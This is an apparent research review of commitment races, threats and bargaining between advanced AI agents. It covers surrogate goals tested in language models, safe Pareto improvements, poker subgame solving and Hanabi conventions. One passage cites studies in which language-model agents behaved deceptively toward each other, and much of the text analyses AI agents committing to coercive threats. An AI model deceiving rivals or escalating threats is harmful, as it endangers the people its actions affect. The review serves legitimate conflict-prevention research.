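In this race, whether an agent is first depends on what it knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so learning about a rival early can be a disadvantage.

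Agents that try to be fair can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each commit to punishing bullies, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and A can use at most 60 of them. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 37.5 and B receives 62.5. If A punishes any demand above 50 and B punishes any offer below 62.5, they end up in a conflict neither wanted.

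Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may commit while they still know too little to do it well. They would all gain if everybody thought for longer, but each gains by committing before the others do. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by arguing that a program can bind itself just by changing its code, that others may find its commitment easier to believe, and that concern for reputation may restrain an AI less than it restrains a person. These are reasons to worry rather than evidence that races will happen, and he wasn't certain that they would be a big problem.

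### The argument that advanced AI could avoid the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent agents would not need to hurry. An agent loses its advantage when it examines its rival's commitments, for instance by simulating the rival, so it can think for as long as it likes and make its own commitment before examining them.

Two agents that did this could still make incompatible commitments, so the essay proposes graded penalties. Each side claims a share of a pie. If the claims total more than 100%, each side destroys any of the other's share above what its own claim leaves over. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%.

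The extra half a point deters greedy claims. Without it, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, because it would get 70% from a timid rival and lose nothing by overclaiming against a firm one. But the penalties grow quickly with the overlap. If A claims 50% and B claims 80%, A gets nothing and B gets 25%. The proposal depends on both sides guessing each other's claims quite accurately, which superintelligent agents would probably do, according to the essay.

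In a note of 13 April 2025, the author put the chance that the solution works at only 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately before committing. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose A refuses demands above 50, except from rivals that bound themselves before they could learn about this exception. A seems to gain from the exception, since it can't have encouraged those rivals and, with r at 0.7, it raises A's average from 35 to 41. But rivals that bind themselves blindly now get 80, while those that study A first get 50, so blind commitment is again the winning move. The author still thought that graded penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

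### Updateless choice

Some decision theorists think an agent can keep to a policy without a binding device. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the evidence arrived, even if the evidence makes another action look better. If A is updateless and began with r at 0.7, it refuses a demand for 80 although it would now do better to accept. Rivals that understand how A reasons can predict the refusal. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents in a race have a strong incentive to do it early.

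Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, objects that an updateless agent depends on a prior that may be bad. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can still learn anything, and that it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but answers that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which information. Making its actions depend more on information lets the agent respond well in some situations but lets rivals exploit it in others, and the agent has only its prior beliefs to judge which matters more.

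For example, if A's prior puts r at 0.7 but only one rival in ten adapts, A averages 5 when it could have had 20. A could plan to start accepting demands of 80 once more than 60% of rivals have made them. That would correct a bad estimate of r, but it would also give rivals that expect to meet A again a reason to keep demanding 80 until A switches.

Updateless agents with different priors can also clash. If A believes that most rivals adapt and B believes that most targets give in, both may hold firm. Soto is also not convinced that more intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Likewise, smarter agents may find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more than their share.

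One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that all agents would draw the line between calculation and observation in the same place, or that they would all give up the advantage of committing before thinking.

### Policies and unforeseen rivals

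A policy can also fail because the agent overlooked something when choosing it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways to respond when an agent conceives of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of the possibility then, and follows the plan that would have been best under that prior.

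In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a rival that can predict what she will do. She loses 1 if she swerves and 10 in a crash. At first she believes that any rival will swerve if it predicts that she won't, so she plans never to swerve. Then a rival drives straight at her, and she realises that some rivals may be "crazy" and drive straight whatever she plans.

Alice bases her choice on c, the probability she should have given to a crazy rival before the game. She doesn't update on what she has just seen, which would make her certain that this rival is crazy. She loses 10c on average if she never swerves. If she swerves whenever the rival doesn't, she loses 1, because ordinary rivals predict this and drive straight too. She should therefore swerve if c is above one-tenth.

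The 80–20 demand works in the same way. If A never thought of rivals that demand 80 regardless, it effectively set r at 1 and planned to refuse. When the demand brings such rivals to mind, A asks what r it should have started with, and accepts if the answer is below 0.4. A can also reconsider its starting beliefs when B deposits a kind of bond that A's model didn't include. A closed-minded agent would have no plan for the bond or would treat it as meaningless.

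An ordinary rival can take advantage of this by demanding 80 just to make A think of stubborn rivals. Macé and colleagues consider a variant in which the agent returns to its old plan whenever a revision would let rivals exploit it this way. They prefer the version that can be exploited, and the running example supports that choice. If A should have put r at 0.3, it earns 20 by accepting every demand and 15 by refusing every demand, so accepting is better even though some of the rivals are only imitating stubborn ones.

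Choosing the new r is the harder problem. A popular rule for revising beliefs after such a discovery keeps the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged but doesn't set the probability of the new one. A's reply to the 80–20 demand depends on that probability.

### Programs that read each other

Computer agents may be able to make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an example that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other program's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, neither player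 gains by changing theirs. But any difference between the two programs' code ends the cooperation.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) extends the idea to disputes of every kind. Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them, and each program takes the other as an input. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before choosing their programs, Alice and Bob can commit to partial restrictions on which ones they will use. They can also open or close the channels through which they would learn about each other's commitments.

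Even with such flexible programs, two capable agents may make incompatible demands. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) examines three ways Bob might try to prevent this. In the 80–20 example, Alice may demand 80, and Bob has to decide how to respond.

Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can include a clause that demands more from anyone who has looked, because a person who looks probably intends to adapt to it. Suppose Bob expects to get 20 if he looks. If he locks in a demand for 50 without looking, he gets 50 if Alice's program accepts it and nothing if it doesn't. His expected payoff is higher without looking if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 0.4, although he might still look if he dislikes risk. Even if Alice can't write such a clause, she can watch the server where the programs are registered and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob has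 looked.

Bob could instead submit a program that demands 50 but settles for 20 if Alice's demand conflicts with 50. This avoids a breakdown against a program that always asks for 80. But it gives Alice a reason to ask for 80 whenever she faces a program that will settle for 20, even if she would otherwise have asked for 50. Bob may therefore leave out the fallback and accept some risk of conflict.

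Bob might also count on Alice to reason as he does. If both follow the same decision theory, each might take their own choice of a fair demand as evidence that the other will choose the same. DiGiovanni objects that two agents can share a decision theory and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. For example, two updateless agents who face the 80–20 demand will choose opposite policies if one puts r at 0.5 and the other at 0.3.

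He shows only that avoiding incompatible demands can require an agent to give something up, and that some agents may be unwilling to do so. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable or that it is rational to risk it. There is little experimental evidence so far. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites studies in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

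### Plausible beliefs in place of equilibrium

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton did this for agents who commit at the same time and can reveal private information conditionally. They proved that an equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. Because there are so many equilibria, Bob still can't work out which program Alice has chosen.

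DiGiovanni now considers it too strong to assume that Bob's program is the best reply to Alice's, because Bob may have a good reason not to find out what Alice's program is. He suggests asking what beliefs Alice and Bob could plausibly have about each other, and what each would choose given those beliefs.

In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, agents learn about each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni argues that Alice can't tell how far to extrapolate from Bob's earlier choices, because they depended on what he believed at the time and the stakes may have been much lower. DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that rational agents can predict one another just by examining their own reasoning. He thinks it more realistic that there are several clusters of rational agents, and that similarity allows accurate predictions only within a cluster.

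His approach gives fewer definite predictions than an equilibrium would, but it can expose loose arguments. For example, Bob benefits from ignoring one of Alice's offers only if considering it would lead to a worse deal for him. Some offers may not have that effect, so Bob's wish to "move first" isn't enough to show that he will ignore every offer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, defines them in its April 2026 research agenda as changes in how agents bargain that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

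Suppose B has committed itself to demanding 80 and also threatens that, if A refuses, it will spend 10 on a hostile advertising campaign that would cost A 40.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 20 | 80 |
| A refuses and B runs the campaign | −40 | −10 |
| A refuses and B burns 10 of its own money | 0 | −10 |
| A refuses and both walk away | 0 | 0 |

A's owner can protect itself with a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. The owner makes its agent care exactly as much about stopping B from burning 10 as about stopping the campaign. If the agent gives in to the threat of a campaign half the time, it then also gives in to the threat of burning money half the time. B averages 35 with either threat, but the owner averages 10 when B threatens to burn money and −10 when B threatens a campaign. To give B a reason to switch threats, the agent can respond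 the same way if B threatens to burn slightly less than 10.

In another version, called renegotiation, both sides change their programs. A's program still demands 50 and B's still demands 80. But if the demands conflict and each side can see that the other is willing to renegotiate, both walk away. A then gets 0 instead of −40, and B gets 0 instead of −10. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar case in which two AIs demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor's values, and one threatens to set off a doomsday device.

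Alice can't exploit renegotiation the way she could exploit Bob's clause for settling at 20. As DiGiovanni explains, a renegotiating program needn't lower its demand. It behaves differently only if the other side demands no more than it would have without renegotiation, so a rival that raises its demand loses the benefit.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied when each side would choose to renegotiate without having agreed to beforehand. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) explains their main result. Under certain assumptions, each side prefers to use a program that, if the other side uses such a program too, guarantees it at least what it would get from its least favorite efficient agreement. In one example, two countries dispute a territory worth 100,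 and a war would do each of them damage worth 50. Each country's least favorite agreement gives the other side everything, so the guarantee is 0, which is much better than a war but no better than surrender.

The theorem can't guarantee more in general, because each country may expect the other to give way and so insist on its own favourite outcome even as the fallback.

### Surrogate goals in language models

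For a surrogate goal to work, A's agent must respond to the substitute threat just as it would to the real one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could do this. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an expensive directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat.

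The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat, sampling 20 responses per scenario. They had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. They then compared several ways of adding the surrogate goal.

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 received further training on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
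- A three-step method asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision. (A variant added training for the rewriting step.)

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that made the decision never saw the surrogate threat. If it had, it might have noticed that burning money wouldn't harm the user, and refused more often.

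Fine-tuning reproduced the usual responses most closely, and the three-step method came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. But a surrogate goal should leave the rest of the agent's behaviour alone. An agent that really cares about burning money might, for example, waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody made a threat.

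| Method | Match with usual responses to threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often.

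These results show that a fairly simple procedure can produce the required behaviour, at least when the threat is easy to recognise and the only choices are to give in or refuse. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and the fine-tuning was done in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

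The experiment also didn't include a real opponent, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right response is harder to define if the target has more options. For example, a restaurant owner might answer damaging rumours with advertisements, but has no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money.

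### When both sides would take part

A surrogate goal makes refusing a threat less harmful to A's owner, but it doesn't determine whether A should refuse. In the advertising campaign example, the agent gave in half the time because it would have done so without the surrogate goal. If the owner sees that refusals now do less harm and instructs the agent always to refuse, B's average payoff falls from 35 to −10. B would then prefer to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the campaign.

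B therefore needs some assurance that A won't bargain harder because of the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of this condition. The first requires A to demand what it would have demanded if B had declined to take part. The second requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would decline. Suppose A demands 60 whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that B would decline. That satisfies the first version but not the second. The Center hasn't settled which version rivals would insist on.

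The guarantee for renegotiating programs also requires each side to believe that its willingness to renegotiate won't make rivals that decline to take part bargain harder against it. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds this plausible if rivals respond to the details of A's program, since a rival that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But rivals that are afraid to look closely might respond only to the fact that A renegotiates, and treat it as a sign of weakness. The published proof also assumes that the two sides commit independently, and that each can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. The Center's unpublished work suggests that independent commitment may not be essential.

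Two sides can also want different safe improvements. If one fallback favours A and another favours B, choosing between them is a new bargaining problem. The guaranteed minimum limits the damage if they fail to agree, but it doesn't settle which fallback they use.

Finally, an agent or its developers may rule out these arrangements by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal first has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it cares whether the rival carries out the substitute threat. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that the threat will do no real harm, the demands may be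 too high for any rival to cooperate.

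## Responding safely without deciding what the action meant

A policy fixed in advance only helps with moves that somebody thought of. Poker programs face bets they have no plan for in almost every match, because the game allows far more bets than a program can prepare for. Their designers have found ways to compute a sound reply during play without working out why the opponent made the bet.

### Rounding an unforeseen bet

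In no-limit poker, a player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. A stack of 20,000 chips allows about 20,000 different bets, so programs plan for a simplified game, called an abstraction, with only a few bet sizes. For years they treated any other bet as if it were one of the planned ones. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives an example in which the plan covers bets of 10,000 and 15,000, and the opponent bets 12,000.

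Treating this 12,000-chip bet as 10,000 can make the program call when it should fold. If the pot held 10,000 chips before the bet, a call costs 12,000 and can win 22,000, so it is profitable only if the chance of winning is above about 35%. For a bet of 10,000, the threshold would be about 33.3%, so a program that rounds down will wrongly call with a 34% chance. An opponent that knows this can bet slightly less than 12,500 with a strong hand, and the program will call as often as if the bet were 10,000. To bluff, the opponent can bet slightly more than 12,500, and the program will fold as often as if the bet were 15,000.

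Some programs rounded an unexpected bet up or down at random, or blended the replies planned for the two nearest bet sizes. This hides the rounding threshold, but the program still misjudges the price of calling. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* recounts that in 2017 Lisý and Bowling used a method called local best response to exploit even the best programs of this kind by huge margins.

A could make the same mistake with the 80–20 demand. If its plan covers only a demand for 50, it responds to 80 as it would to 50, the nearest demand in its plan, and accepts. It would accept a demand for 99 for the same reason.

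### Solving the rest of the game again

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program that starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. When the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't cover, the program calculates a new response instead of rounding the bet to one that the blueprint does cover.

1. It adds the bet to the game and builds the part of the game that follows, allowing for every hand the opponent might hold. Game theorists call this part a subgame.
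2. For each of those hands, it estimates how much the opponent could have won by making the best planned move instead.
3. It looks for a strategy in the subgame that leaves the opponent no better off than that, whichever hand the opponent holds.
4. It adds this strategy to the blueprint, and starts again if the opponent makes another unplanned bet.

The program never has to decide why the opponent made the bet. If the bet is unprofitable with every hand, the opponent has no reason to make it. This relies on a result from *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013). A program can change its strategy in one subgame without making its whole strategy more exploitable, provided the change doesn't raise the opponent's best possible payoff at any point where that subgame begins. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than an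 optimal strategy would. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes another poker program, has a similar lemma. The lemma caps the opponent's earnings with each hand at what its best available action would have earned, so the cap is the same whichever bet the opponent made.

The guarantee weakens if the estimates in step 2 are wrong. For one version of the method, Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest it could have reached by changing its play in those subgames. But payoffs seem easier to estimate than strategies. In one small poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% as large as the full game. An opponent could beat one of the resulting strategies by 112 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. Yet they estimated from the abstraction that the second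 player would win 35 thousandths per hand on average, close to the true figure of 37.

They tested the method on a game in which one player could bet half the pot, three-quarters of it or all of it, but the other player's plan left out the three-quarter bet. The second player's strategy was exploitable by 1.465 big blinds per hand with rounding, compared with 0.119 to 0.150 with the various forms of subgame solving. In January 2017 their program Libratus, which used nested subgame solving from the third round of betting, became the first to defeat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em, beating four leading specialists over 120,000 hands.

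Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, greatly reduced the computation the method needs by stopping the calculation partway through the game, where the opponent chooses among several ways of playing the rest. In their test with a three-quarter-pot bet, a program that allowed for only one continuation did worse than rounding, so assuming too much about an opponent's future play can be as harmful as misreading its last move. With 16 continuations, the program did almost as well as if the bet had been in its plan from the start.

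### Letting the opponent choose its past

A simpler approach is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, use Bayes' rule to work out which hands it probably holds, and choose the best reply to that belief. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving. It can't start from an unplanned bet because the blueprint doesn't define the probability of reaching that point, as Brown and Sandholm point out. The program has to go back to the position before the bet, add the bet to the opponent's options, and solve the game from there.

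The approach can fail even when every probability is well defined. In Brown and Sandholm's game Coin Toss, player 1 sees how a coin landed and can sell it for 0.50 if heads or −0.50 if tails. If player 1 plays on instead, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right.

Suppose that under the blueprint, player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin then shows heads with probability 0.6, so player 2's best reply is to guess heads every time. But player 1 can exploit this by selling heads and playing on with tails, for an average of 0.75. If player 2 guessed heads only a quarter of the time, player 1 could average no more than 0.

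Safe methods replace the assumption about the opponent's earlier play with a gadget game, which is the subgame with an extra choice for the opponent at the start. For each piece of private information it might hold, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff equal to what it could have won against the blueprint. The starting probabilities depend only on chance and the program's own earlier moves, so they are the same whatever strategy the opponent used to get there.

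Suppose the blueprint in Coin Toss has player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit 1 the rest of the time. Playing on is then worth 0 to player 1 when the coin is heads and 0.50 when it is tails. If player 2 stops forfeiting and guesses heads between 50% and 75% of the time, playing on is worth no more to player 1 than before, whichever side the coin shows. Always guessing heads fails the test because playing on with tails would then be worth 1.

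The best strategy, guessing heads 25% of the time, also fails because it raises the value of playing on with heads from 0 to 0.50. Brown and Sandholm corrected this by accounting for the opponent's other options. Player 1 could have sold the heads for 0.50 anyway, so player 2 can safely allow that much.

### Safe replies that look equally good

A gadget game can have many equilibria, and a program may pick a bad one. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show this in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* with a modified version of Matching Pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then chooses heads, tails or forfeit, winning 1 for a match, getting nothing for a mismatch and losing 1 for forfeiting. Player 1's blueprint is to forfeit half the time and choose heads half the time, which is poor because forfeiting is always the worst option.

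| Player 1's strategy | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: half forfeit, half heads | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Three-quarters heads, one-quarter tails | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half heads, half tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the gadget game, player 2 can decline to enter, which gives player 1 the blueprint's payoff of 0 or −0.5. All three strategies give player 2 no reason to enter, so they are all equilibria with the same value. But in the full game, player 2 can't opt out, and the strategies perform very differently. The middle row shows the solution to a later variant, the max-margin gadget, which maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. That solution beats the blueprint but isn't optimal.

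Player 1's reply has no effect in the gadget game if player 2 never enters. Kubíček and colleagues therefore make player 2 take every option in the added choice with a small positive probability, which they shrink towards zero. Sequential equilibrium uses the same kind of trembles, but here they occur only at the added choice. With these trembles, forfeiting is no longer an equilibrium, because player 1 does better with heads or tails if player 2 ever enters. Kubíček and colleagues also prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, there is one that survives this refinement and does at least as well wherever the subgame begins.

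The relative sizes of the trembles still matter. The researchers set them using the blueprint's forecast of the opponent's play, with a minimum of 0.001. That minimum is arbitrary, but a bad forecast can do less damage here than in unsafe solving because it only helps the program choose among safe replies.

They tested the refinement on small versions of three games, Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's dice, with 45 blueprints of varying quality for each. In some cases, it cut exploitability by more than 50% compared with ordinary gadget-game equilibria. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. With the blueprint as its forecast, the refined method performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping the guarantee.

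Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* why even a correct forecast is not enough to respond safely. In their version of Matching Pennies, player 1 wins 1 for matching on heads and 2 for matching on tails. In equilibrium, player 2 chooses heads two-thirds of the time. Every strategy then earns player 1 two-thirds on average, so a program that forecasts this correctly could settle on always choosing heads. It would win nothing if player 2 switched to tails. The paper also extends gadget games to neural networks, without ever having to build the whole subgame explicitly. In Battleship, programs that did this extra computation during play won over 80% of games against opponents that didn't.

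A safe reply may still be bad if the original plan, or blueprint, was bad. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors blueprint that always plays rock. Any other strategy would do worse against scissors, so both kinds of gadget game return the blueprint unchanged, and it always loses to paper.

### A safe reply to the 80–20 demand

By the same principle, A should choose a reply that leaves B no better off demanding 80 than asking for 50, whether B is bound or free. The thresholds from the D1 test show how often A can accept. In the basic version, a free B gains if A accepts at all, so A must always refuse.

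In the costly-bluff variant, the bound B has the lower threshold, so A can accept with a probability of at most 0.4. Because A keeps to the lower threshold, it doesn't need to decide which type made the demand, as it would under D1. The forecast that everybody asks for 50 then holds in both versions.

The best safe reply still depends on A's belief. A does best to refuse outright if q is below 0.6 and to accept 40% of the time if q is above 0.6.

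| A's reply in the costly-bluff variant | B is bound | B is free |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | A 0, B 30 | A 50, B 10 |
| Accept 40% of the time | A 8, B 50 | A 38, B 38 |
| Always accept | A 20, B 80 | A 20, B 80 |

In poker, every chip the opponent fails to win goes to the program, so limiting the opponent's winnings also limits the program's losses. In bargaining, both sides can lose. If a bound B demands 80 in the basic version and A refuses, each ends up with 50 less than if B had asked for half. The safe reply protects A only if it deters the demand. Once a bound B has made the demand anyway, through stubbornness or error, A gets nothing by refusing.

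If A instead wanted the highest guaranteed payoff for itself, it would accept and be certain of 20. But then every B would gain by demanding 80. A therefore has to choose between maximizing its own guaranteed payoff and limiting B's payoff as much as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the same strategy does both.

In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) study what can replace the two-player guarantee in games with more players, where one opponent's gain may be another's loss. The poker program Pluribus played six-player games without such a guarantee. Li and Huang measure safety by the most any player could gain by changing its own strategy. Their bound on how much a new reply can raise this figure includes a "structural tax", which depends on how much the players' combined payoff can vary. The tax is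 zero in poker without a house fee because the combined payoff never changes. In the basic 80–20 demand, by contrast, the combined payoff is 100 if the two agree and 0 if the talks fail.

Li and Huang's bound can be used to check each new reply. In three-player versions of two small poker games, recalculating without a check made things noticeably worse in 80% of cases in Kuhn and 12% in Leduc. A program that kept its blueprint whenever the bound was too high avoided every harmful change.

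This check wouldn't resolve A's problem, though. The tax is weighted by the chance that the original plan reaches the subgame, so the tax on a zero-probability demand is zero. This is reasonable if the aim is to ensure that nobody gains by leaving the plan. But a plan to refuse 80 can pass the check even though refusing leaves A with nothing when B is bound.

### Off-belief learning

A different approach comes from the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. Players can give a limited number of hints, each telling a partner which of their cards have a given colour or number. Programs that train only with copies of themselves tend to invent private codes, such as using a colour hint to mean "play this card". These codes cause mistakes when the programs play with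 an unfamiliar partner.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everybody to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. Let h be what the agent has observed and τ a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The agent values its position as

V(h) = Σ P(τ | h, π₀) × V₁(τ),

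where the sum covers every history that fits h, and V₁(τ) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from that point.

If π₀ picks among the legal moves at random, every legal move has a positive probability and Bayes' rule always applies. If it also ignores private information, the choice of move tells the agent nothing about the hidden cards. Only the literal content of the observations counts, which gives what Hu and colleagues call the grounded belief:

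P(τ | h) = P(τ) × Π P(oₜ | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × Π P(oₜ | τ′).

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, each product runs over all steps so far, and the sum runs over all possible histories τ′. The probability of the partner's actions doesn't appear.

A toy game in "Off-Belief Learning" shows why it matters to separate past from future. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or take 0.5. Agents that trained with themselves used the light as a code, but half of them used the opposite code from the rest, so unfamiliar pairs often scored −10. An agent that assumed a random partner throughout ended the game at once, because it expected Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet. The off-belief agent, which assumed random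 play only for past moves, gave up 5 points to show Bob the pet, trusted him to guess correctly and scored 5 with every partner trained in the same way.

The method can also be repeated in levels, using the policy from one level as π₀ for the next. In two-player Hanabi, the level 1 policy averaged 20.92 when playing with itself, and the level 4 policy averaged 24.10. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the scores were almost as high, at 20.85 and 23.76.

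Suppose A uses level 1 for the 80–20 demand, and π₀ makes the demand equally often whether B is bound or free. Then q stays at 0.2 and A refuses, as it would under passive conjectures. But A doesn't have to believe that B acted at random. It still expects a free B to respond sensibly to a refusal by lowering its demand.

"Random" also needs a careful definition. If a bound B chooses at random between two demands and a free B among ten, the bound B is five times as likely to make any given demand open to both, which raises q to 0.56. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) notes a similar but much smaller effect in Hanabi. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand, and even a random hint reveals a little about it.

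The ratio problem returns at level 2. Hu and colleagues use a setting called temperature to determine how often a policy picks an inferior action. Suppose that in the costly-bluff variant B chooses only between 50 and 80. With a temperature of 5, a level-2 A puts q at about 0.93 and accepts, but with a temperature of 10 it puts q at about 0.55 and refuses. Hu and colleagues left extending their method to competitive and mixed-motive games for future work.

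### What literal reading loses

Fukushima and colleagues measure how much Hanabi players rely on more than the literal content of hints. When a player plays a card, the hints and visible cards determine an exact probability that the play will fail. For example, if eight unseen card copies fit what the player knows about the card and three of them are playable, the literal failure probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If the partner's choices revealed nothing beyond their literal content, the gap would be zero over many games. In simulations built to meet this condition, it was −0.01 percentage points.

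| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier when hints are read literally, yet they fail less often than level-1 agents. This gap shows that a partner's choices carried extra information, but it doesn't measure how much. The gap can also arise without an agreed code, for instance if a partner tends to give hints about playable cards.

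*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) finds that much of what the literal reader misses is one simple rule: a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level-5 agents play a card immediately after such a hint, the literal failure probability averages 41.1%, but only 0.8% of the plays fail. These plays account for about three-quarters of the level-5 gap. Blocking them lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07, partly because the agents often played the same cards a turn later. Forbidding agents to play any card based on a colour hint alone lowered the score by 5.77 points.

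A partner's silence can be informative too. When level-1 agents play their newest card without a hint about it, they fail more often than the literal probability predicts. Level-5 agents fail much less often than predicted, possibly because they infer that their partner would have warned them about a dangerous card.

Human players also use hints about one card to tell a partner to play another. In one such situation, a literal reading of the hint predicted that 69.6% of plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. These players came from a community that teaches such conventions, so they aren't typical. None of the five agent levels learned to use hints this way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed starting policy may be unable to express such conventions.

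In Hanabi, partners want each other to understand their hints, so ignoring the extra meaning hurts both of them. In a negotiation, B may want A to misunderstand, and a literal reader is hard to mislead. But a literal reader also ignores accurate evidence. If nine in ten demands for 80 come from bound rivals, an A that keeps q at 0.2 and refuses them all gets 5 on average, when it could have had 20 by accepting.

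## Representing how a rival will react to a surprise

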